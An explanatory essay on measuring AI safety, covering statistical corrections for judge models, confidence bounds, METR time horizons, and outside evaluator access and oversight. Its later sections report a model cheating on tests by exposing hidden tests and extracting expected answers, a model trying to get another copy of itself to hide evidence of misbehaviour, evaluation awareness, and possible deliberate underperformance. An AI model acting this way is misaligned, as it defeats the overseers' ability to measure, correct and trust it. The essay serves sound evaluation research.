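The first term is the dangerous answers that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

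Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The correction works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance.

Suppose the judge flags 18 of the 600 dosing answers, or 3%. Its sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity is 0.98, much better than either judge in the table. The corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.83, or about 1.2%. That is about seven dangerous answers. The judge caught six of them, and its other 12 flags are false alarms.

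With only 600 answers, the 95% interval for the flagged rate runs from about 1.6% to 4.4%. The formula converts this to a true rate between 0 and a little under 2.9%, with the lower end raised to 0 because it comes out slightly negative. The company's limit of 0.5% lies inside this interval, so the test can't show whether the chatbot meets it. A company that requires evidence of safety before a release would have to wait.

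Even this interval is too narrow, because the company has only estimated the judge's error rates. The corrected rate would be 0 if the specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.98, and 2.4% if it were 0.99. Suppose the company estimated the error rates from 200 safe answers, 4 of which the judge wrongly flagged, and 100 unsafe answers, 85 of which it caught. The judge's actual false-alarm rate could then be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty, and its basic version extends the chatbot's interval up to about 4%.

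More labels would help, especially on safe answers. When failures are rare, almost all the uncertainty about the judge comes from its false alarms. Under Lee and colleagues' approximate rule, this company should label about 12 safe answers for every unsafe one.

The company could also use human labels alone. If the pharmacists had labelled 300 randomly chosen test answers instead of using those 300 labels to check the judge, the margin of error around a rate of 1.2% would have been about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage when about half of the answers fail. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and human labels alone gave more precise results than any of the judges. On an easier benchmark, one judge did better than human labels alone.

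When failures are rare, the judge is more useful for choosing which answers a pharmacist should read. She could check the 18 flagged answers in under half an hour and remove the false alarms. If six were dangerous and the judge's sensitivity really is 0.85, the estimate would still be 1.2%, but the interval would shrink to roughly 0.4% to 2.5%. She should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, since the estimate depends on how many dangerous ones the judge misses.

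The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the test as in the labelled sample, though the share of unsafe answers can differ between the two. The International Network suggests another method, prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's score by the average difference between human and machine verdicts. Lee and colleagues show that this method can be biased when the share of unsafe answers differs, as it would if the company labelled an unusually large number of bad answers. A random sample of the test answers avoids this bias but may contain very few dangerous ones.

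Neither method helps if the judge finds one system's mistakes easier to spot than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators justify using the same error rates for several models. When two models score almost the same, a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses the company's question of whether a failure rate is above a fixed limit when the judge is imperfect. Its experiments on answer safety use limits from 1% to 99%, so even the lowest is twice the chatbot's limit.

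### Error bars, repeated runs and related questions

A score is uncertain even if the grading is perfect, because another 600 questions would have given a different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions that somebody could have asked. For results that are simply pass or fail, the standard error is

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

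where s is the share of answers that pass and n is the number of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If the chatbot passes 96% of 600 questions, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points and the interval runs from 94.4% to 97.6%. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, safety benchmarks typically report a score without any such interval.

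The right interval depends on what the company wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider range is harder to estimate and needs a wider interval, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark while it remains unclear whether they differ in general. The company needs to estimate accuracy on the wider range because patients will ask questions that aren't among its 600.

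Asking each question several times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the chatbot answering the same question differently. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of the questions is evenly spread, asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times halves it. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the questions stay the same. Five answers to each of 600 questions therefore don't count as 3,000 separate tests.

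NIST illustrates this with two reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question about small tables fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others, so adding questions would improve that test most. Questions about logical fallacies varied less in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently, so repeated runs would help more there. A tester could also make the answers more consistent by lowering the temperature, but Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour being tested. The company should test at the same temperature it uses in its product.

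For groups of related questions, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between results within each group. He found that it was 1.10 times the ordinary standard error on one set of reading questions, 3.05 times on another that had many questions per passage, and 1.88 times on 250 maths problems translated into ten languages. The 2,500 maths items therefore gave about as much information as 700 unrelated ones. If the medicines company asks the same dosing question in English and Spanish, it should treat the two versions as a group.

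*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles rewordings similarly. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, always drawing a question together with all its rewordings.

These formulas leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt, judge and temperature. Changing any one of these can be enough to reverse a ranking, according to Messing (2026) in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites his finding that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the chatbot, its margin of 1.6 points should be between 2.7 and 4. Adding questions would narrow the interval, but the score would still depend on one prompt and one judge. The company could run part of the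 test with a second set of judging instructions and see how far the score moves.

### When the test finds no failures

Miller's formula breaks down when every answer passes. It then gives a standard error of 0, as if 600 good answers had proved that the chatbot never fails. The company can use the upper limit of about 3/n instead, which comes from setting the chance of a clean result in n independent tests to 5%:

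(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

The limit of 0.5% on dosing questions requires about 600 clean tests. The company would need about 30,000 to show directly that the chatbot gives a dangerous dosing answer in less than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations. At a minute each, a pharmacist would take 500 hours to read them. Testing only dosing questions avoids nearly all that work, but the result then depends on the estimate that 2% of conversations concern doses.

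A rule that allows no failures will also reject many good chatbots. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the limit. The chance of 600 clean answers is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%, so the chatbot would fail the test almost half the time. A larger test can allow a failure or two and still support the same limit:

| Dangerous answers allowed | Questions needed to show a rate below 0.5% | Chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
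|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |

The company has to choose the row before it starts. If it plans for 600 questions, finds one failure and then adds another 350, the chatbot gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The bound also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what patients ask, that the chatbot doesn't change during or after the test, and that the grading catches every dangerous answer. It's easy to adjust for missed answers. If the judge catches 85% of dangerous answers and a pharmacist finds that all its flags are false alarms, the limit is about 3 ÷ (0.85 × 600), or 0.59%. The company would need about 706 questions to bring the limit back to 0.5%.

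Variants of one prompt don't count as independent tests. If the company rewords 20 questions 30 times each and the chatbot gives essentially the same answer to every version, finding no failures puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 14%, not the 0.5% that 600 independent questions would give. Rewordings are still useful for checking whether a misspelt drug name leads the chatbot to answer wrongly, but they provide little evidence about drugs that the 20 questions leave out.

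### Misread scores

People often read a difference as an improvement when chance could explain it. Suppose the old version of the chatbot fails 24 of 600 questions and the new one fails 18. Twelve of the failed questions are the same for both, which leaves 12 that only the old version fails and 6 that only the new one fails. The new version fails 1 percentage point less often, but the margin of error on that difference is 1.4 points. The margin would be 2.1 points if the company ignored that both versions answered the same questions, which is why Miller recommends comparing results question by question. In one of his examples, reliably detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions.

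The risk grows with the number of comparisons. If the company compares two equally good versions in ten unrelated categories, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference is about 40%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, adjusts for this by counting every comparison, including any the user might not have reported.

An average can hide a high failure rate in one category, and a test that is large enough overall may have too few questions in that category to reveal it. If 150 of the 600 dosing questions are in Spanish and the chatbot fails none of those, the upper limit on its failure rate in Spanish is about 2%, four times the rate the company tolerates. To show that the chatbot's failure rate is tolerable in each language, the company needs about 600 questions in each. The International Network recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk,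 so the company should report the result for the worse language alongside the average.

A good score is also less trustworthy when the judge and the chatbot use models from the same family. Models that share training data may have the same gaps in their knowledge, and the judge might also favour a familiar writing style. This is a reasonable inference, but the studies described here did not measure it, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found shared errors even among judges from different developers. The company can check by having judges from two families grade the same pharmacist-labelled answers. If the related judge misses more of the dangerous ones, the company should use the other.

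### Parts that others could share

The most expensive of these resources is a set of answers with reliable human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes with two new datasets. One keeps only the kinds of request that judges grade most reliably, which raised their average accuracy to 70%. A test built on it would leave out harms that judges grade less reliably. The other contains 971 answers that most judges graded incorrectly, which makes it useful for testing new judges.

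A pharmacists' association could collect several chatbots' answers about medicines, in English and Spanish, and have its members label them. It could keep some of the labeled answers private so that judges can't learn them in training. Each company would then need to label only a smaller sample of its own chatbot's answers, to check that the judge makes errors at similar rates on them.

Somebody could also test judges on such a set and publish the results for each language and subject. The results would have to include the judge's exact version and instructions, because changing either may alter its errors. If a provider updated a hosted judge without notice, the judge would need testing again.

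The statistical code is the easiest part to share, and much of it already exists. Lee and colleagues have published a Python version of their correction, and Inspect calculates ordinary standard errors. *evalci* handles clustered standard errors and estimates how many questions a comparison needs, but the company still has to tell the software which questions are related.

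## Testing models that outgrow or recognise the tests

A frontier developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon hopes for a low score, whereas the medicines company wants its chatbot to score well on dosing questions. If the model can't do the dangerous task even when testers help it as much as they can, it is safe to release with respect to that task. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It suited earlier models, which failed most such tests, but a developer can't use it once its model passes.

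### What a pass and a failure are worth

Testers usually make the test easier than the real task. A model that can't answer exam questions about growing a virus is very unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the work. Failing the test is therefore good evidence that a model is safe, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because the real work takes skills that the exam leaves out.

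Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon. They give it an exam that a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time and a harmless one would pass 5% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6%. Two years later, even harmless models know the textbooks and pass 90% of the time, so a pass raises the chance from 10% to only 10.5%. The exam is now saturated, which means that leading models all score near the maximum. A pass doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer point to a failed exam as evidence that it is safe.

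Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has asked for tests that resist saturation and can show that a serious risk exists as well as rule one out. Such a test has to closely resemble the real task, which makes it expensive and sometimes dangerous in itself.

### The "evals gap" two years on

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (November 2024) warned early on that the tests needed for rigorous statements about safety could outpace the tests available, in both number and quality. More capable models can do more things, so testers have more to cover, and each test takes longer to build because agents need complex tasks instead of questions. A small team could spend months on one good set of tests, and running it was often only about 10% of the total effort. Apollo Research also pointed out that nobody has a principled way to measure how hard testers tried to bring out a model's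 abilities, so a failed test is weaker evidence than it seems that a model lacks an ability.

Apollo Research builds evaluations and wanted more funding for such work, so it had an interest in this diagnosis, which relied partly on informal conversations. Much of the forecast has still held up. Apollo cited SWE-bench Verified, whose coding problems engineers had checked by hand, as an example of a successful repair, but OpenAI's audit has since found many of those problems flawed too.

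The complaint that there are too few tests looks weaker now that anyone can install a library such as Inspect Evals. But another hundred tests of the same difficulty would not help a developer whose model passes them all. Apollo Research thought that money, people and time could close the gap, and METR has since tried to close it for one important kind of test.

### How METR ran out of long tasks

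METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it, not the time the agent takes. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

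Here t is the task's length, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

To estimate the horizon h, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so a single faulty task could shift the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR now marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

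The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human times could lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the reduction might be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A later re-analysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

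The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, although he couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for its harder tasks. But a safety threshold is a level of ability, so a developer may know that horizons double every few months and still not know whether its latest model has reached the level that calls for more safeguards.

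The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

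Benchmarks need harder tasks to avoid saturation, but adding them also changes the results of older models, which makes it harder to compare results over time. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 minutes on the new one, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If a developer had set a threshold of three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it before the update and above it afterwards. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

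### Three scores for one model

A model can also pass tasks without doing them. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

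| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. The middle interval extends to more than five working years.

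None of the three rules is satisfactory. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with software engineering skill when it showed a different and worrying skill, breaking into the test. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which METR needed most. The instructions may also have contributed to the cheating, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

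METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That inference is reasonable for a typical new model, but the trend can't reveal a model that departs from it, and safety tests most need to catch such models.

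### Harder tasks that need human graders

In November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the additions include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks in which success is partly a matter of judgement.

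In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is therefore presumably lower than the one METR would use in its own work. In another of these, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

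Models still have room to improve on these tasks, but the tasks don't fully restore the inability argument. A model that designs poor evaluations can still speed up AI research if people supply the ideas and leave the programming to it. METR's own staff also grade the new tasks, which limits how many results METR can collect. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

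### Judgement in place of a score

Anthropic and OpenAI now supplement such tests with evidence from their own research staff. The change is clearest for AI research, where both companies want to know how much their current models speed up the development of the next models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model, includes a summary by METR (2026). METR had ten business days to test the model and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It did not assess whether the model had crossed any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so that decision still rested with the company. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card includes an estimate that AI had sped up research by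 at least 1.5 times.

METR separately studied the question from inside the company for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also drew on informal polls and interviews. Employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average.

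Those two numbers measure different things, and the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Someone may write code 12 times as fast and then wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Early adopters of a tool may also be the people it helps most. The 1.9 figure is firmer, but it comes from benchmark scores, so any flaws in the benchmarks affect it too. It also doesn't establish what caused the acceleration. METR attributes most of it to AI and rules out faster growth in training compute. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites two economists who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

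Readers can't settle this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, believes Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thinks the published report "is missing too much". Outsiders got less of the underlying evidence than before, although they need more of it when a developer replaces a score with a judgement.

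OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents used by the company's staff completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing one type of software.

If agents complete slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% time horizon on this work is probably around three hours or less. METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours. Naam finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. He puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap probably comes from how people estimate task lengths.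 METR's human times are for someone new to the project, while a company's own researchers know their code and would finish sooner.

Naam makes a good case against reading benchmark horizons as forecasts of ordinary work, but it would be risky to assume that they also overstate what models can do for attackers. An attacker can retry a task until it works, and a break-in attempt either succeeds or doesn't, so hacking resembles the checkable tasks that models do best. OpenAI has classed its Astra model as Critical for cyberattacks even though the company's agents still fail at much of its employees' work.

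### When the model knows it is a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. The model took fewer covert actions when they edited its reasoning to treat the situation as a test, and more when they removed such remarks.

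How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of real situations and never when it knows that it is in a test. If a is the share of tests that it recognises, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × actual rate

If a model recognised 20% of the tests, testers would measure a rate of 4%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognised 90%, they would measure 0.5%, and the score would look eight times better although nothing had changed for users. Testers can't simply calculate the true rate from the measured one, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and it probably recognises artificial scenarios more often than realistic ones.

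A model that recognises a test can distort capability results too. It could deliberately do badly if a high score would bring restrictions, so a low score would no longer show that it lacks the ability. The risk is smaller for the medicines company, since a chatbot that hasn't learned that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together can't give that warning just because it recognises a test. But a chatbot might answer a neatly written exam question more carefully than a patient's misspelt message, which is another reason to test with patients' real wording.

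The newer evidence is less exact. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a great deal about the test environment, but did not report how often. METR also learned of incidents inside OpenAI in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour and reported it. If the next model misbehaved much less, METR might be more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, but a developer that had fixed the problem would get the same result and no credit for it. Outside tests can't distinguish the two cases, so evaluators would need to see how the company trained and monitored the model, and in particular whether it had penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such penalties, which OpenAI refrains from using, could teach the model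 to hide its intentions.

### A realistic trial and its delay

One way to avoid both saturation and evaluation awareness is to measure what people achieve with a model's help. In a study published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with language models or with only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

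This is valuable evidence because laboratory work requires skills that a written exam can't test, such as handling liquids and noticing that a culture has died. A model could score near the maximum on the exam and still give a beginner little help in the lab.

The result is also easy to overread because the percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. The margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, so the models could have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to almost 13%, or lowered it to nearly zero. The trial would have needed about 640 people, roughly four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but even a doubling matters for a weapon that could kill thousands.

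The trial also tested models from the middle of 2025. On METR's enlarged suite, the time horizons of leading models have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, they had more than tripled by the time the results came out. Those horizons measure performance on software tasks, and skill in biology may grow at a different pace. Still, a developer that released a new model in late 2026 couldn't use the trial to show that it was harmless. Recruiting for a larger trial would take longer, so its results would probably be more out of date, though also more precise.

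### What can supplement a test

As tests become less informative, other sources of evidence, such as monitoring, become more useful. Watching for dangerous behaviour in actual use covers situations that no tester thought of and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. METR credited OpenAI for the extensive monitoring that found the incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol. But monitoring detects harm only once it has begun, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Developers should also measure how much their monitoring misses, for instance by planting 100 known attacks in the logs and counting how many raise an alarm.

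Interviews with users can reveal effects that don't appear in tests or logs. The medicines company could ask patients what they did after reading an answer, and might learn that many had stopped reading before the warning about bleeding. The form of the question matters. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. People can still exaggerate when answering such a question, but they have to weigh the tool against something they need.

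A developer can also replace the inability argument with a different safety argument, a written, step-by-step explanation of why the system is acceptable in a particular setting. The developer can concede that the model could help with an attack but argue that safeguards would stop the attacker. Evaluators can test these safeguards however capable the model is, though their test attacks have to improve as real attackers get better models. The medicines company already depends on such an argument, because its model can state the toxic dose of common painkillers.

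A second safeguard helps less if it misses the same requests as the first. Suppose a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and the monitoring behind it misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.5% of dangerous requests get past both. If both use similar language models and miss the same disguised requests, as many as 5% could get past, in which case the second safeguard would have added nothing.

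## Getting the system tested by outsiders

A developer's staff may share assumptions about what an attacker would try. An outside evaluator may have different assumptions and has less to lose from a bad result. At a 2024 workshop described on the blog Freedom to Tinker, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

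### Access and what it yields

An evaluator needs access to the model both with and without its safeguards. If the developer provides only the version with safeguards, a refusal may hide a dangerous ability that an attacker could use with a better jailbreak.

Models can recognise tests, so their answers alone may not be enough to evaluate them. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, which lets them examine a model's inner workings. Developers worry that this could expose trade secrets or the model itself. One option is an enclave, a protected computing environment in which evaluators can study confidential material without taking it away. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes a description of enclaves as a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing".

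Outside evaluators need more than access, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts of a model's work at a company and finds no misbehaviour. If she drew them at random from everything the model did, she can rule out a misbehaviour rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but if the company chose them, she has learned little about the transcripts she didn't see.

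The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Extra time or people would have helped them more than extra files.

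Even a well-staffed test may not predict how a system will behave in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that results vary more when evaluators test a full system instead of a model, and more still when they test several agents. Still, Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Outside testing can therefore support limited conclusions like this one, but it can't guarantee that a system is safe in general.

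### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model, and the developer limited how many requests they could send.

Such a limit can take up most of the time available for a short test. Suppose four evaluators share a connection that accepts 1,000 requests an hour, and one of them wants to run 100 agent tasks five times each, with 30 steps per run. That takes 15,000 requests, or 60 hours at a quarter of the capacity. If she finds a fault in her harness and has to start again, she needs another 60 hours.

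NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to test Astra, and that SecureBio cut back its plans and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, said that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

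Evaluators have little leverage to ask for more access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal mandates would change this.

Evaluators could also separate their work from release dates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told METR how they used and monitored those models. METR designed the exercise to cover each company as a whole and to be repeated periodically. No launch has to wait for such an assessment, so the evaluator is under less pressure to rush. But a company could release a new model between assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies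 already update their systems frequently without giving outsiders access for a new assessment.

### From contract to report

An outside evaluation begins with an agreement about what it should establish, because a vague request to check whether a model is safe lets both sides interpret the result as they like. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's published preferences as four areas and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

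The contract then settles access, staff, payment, confidentiality and the right to publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out such terms in unusual detail. From early December 2026, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They will get a handful of models, the models' unedited written reasoning and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on requests for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

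During the test, the evaluator should record every request the developer refuses, because otherwise readers can't tell a thorough search from a restricted one. Transluce says it will publish this record and explain how refusals affected its conclusions. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

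A developer usually sees an outside reviewer's report before it is published. METR (2025) describes one such case, its review of the methods behind an OpenAI safety study. METR had compared the published study with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had followed one of its recommendations. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats drafts of its studies as confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but the published review gives readers less of the evidence for them.

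OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information too, and Transluce may say publicly if the removals affected its conclusions. Under a stricter term, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because a capable model could do harm inside a company long before its release. The board's committee will get the complete report, but the committee belongs to the same organisation as the company under review.

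### Whether companies act on the findings

A report can reduce risk only if somebody responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how often companies and governments publicly responded. Its researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings.

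The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. They then checked whether the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding.

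The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments did little better, as the researchers found some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse results, and only one case led to binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a company that quietly repaired a fault, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, would still count as not having responded. It may have had a good reason, since a detailed account of a repaired weakness could help attackers find a similar one. But even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the other 77, or 43% of all 179 findings, would have had neither a fix nor a response. A repair that outsiders can't check also gives them no reason to trust the next model.

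The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs, energy and finance. A contract could include a simple version of these procedures. For example, the medicines company could promise to answer each finding in writing within 30 days and let the evaluator repeat the failed tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

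In the autumn of 2026, two frontier developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. NPR reports that Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators would have employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for his company.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage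 of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and intends to test the company's monitoring separately.

These arrangements go further than a shared connection to a nearly finished model. Evaluators can get saved versions of a model from different points in its training, source code, training data and conversations with the people responsible. If a model learned to hide its intentions halfway through training, comparing earlier and later versions might reveal when this began, which a test just before release could not do.

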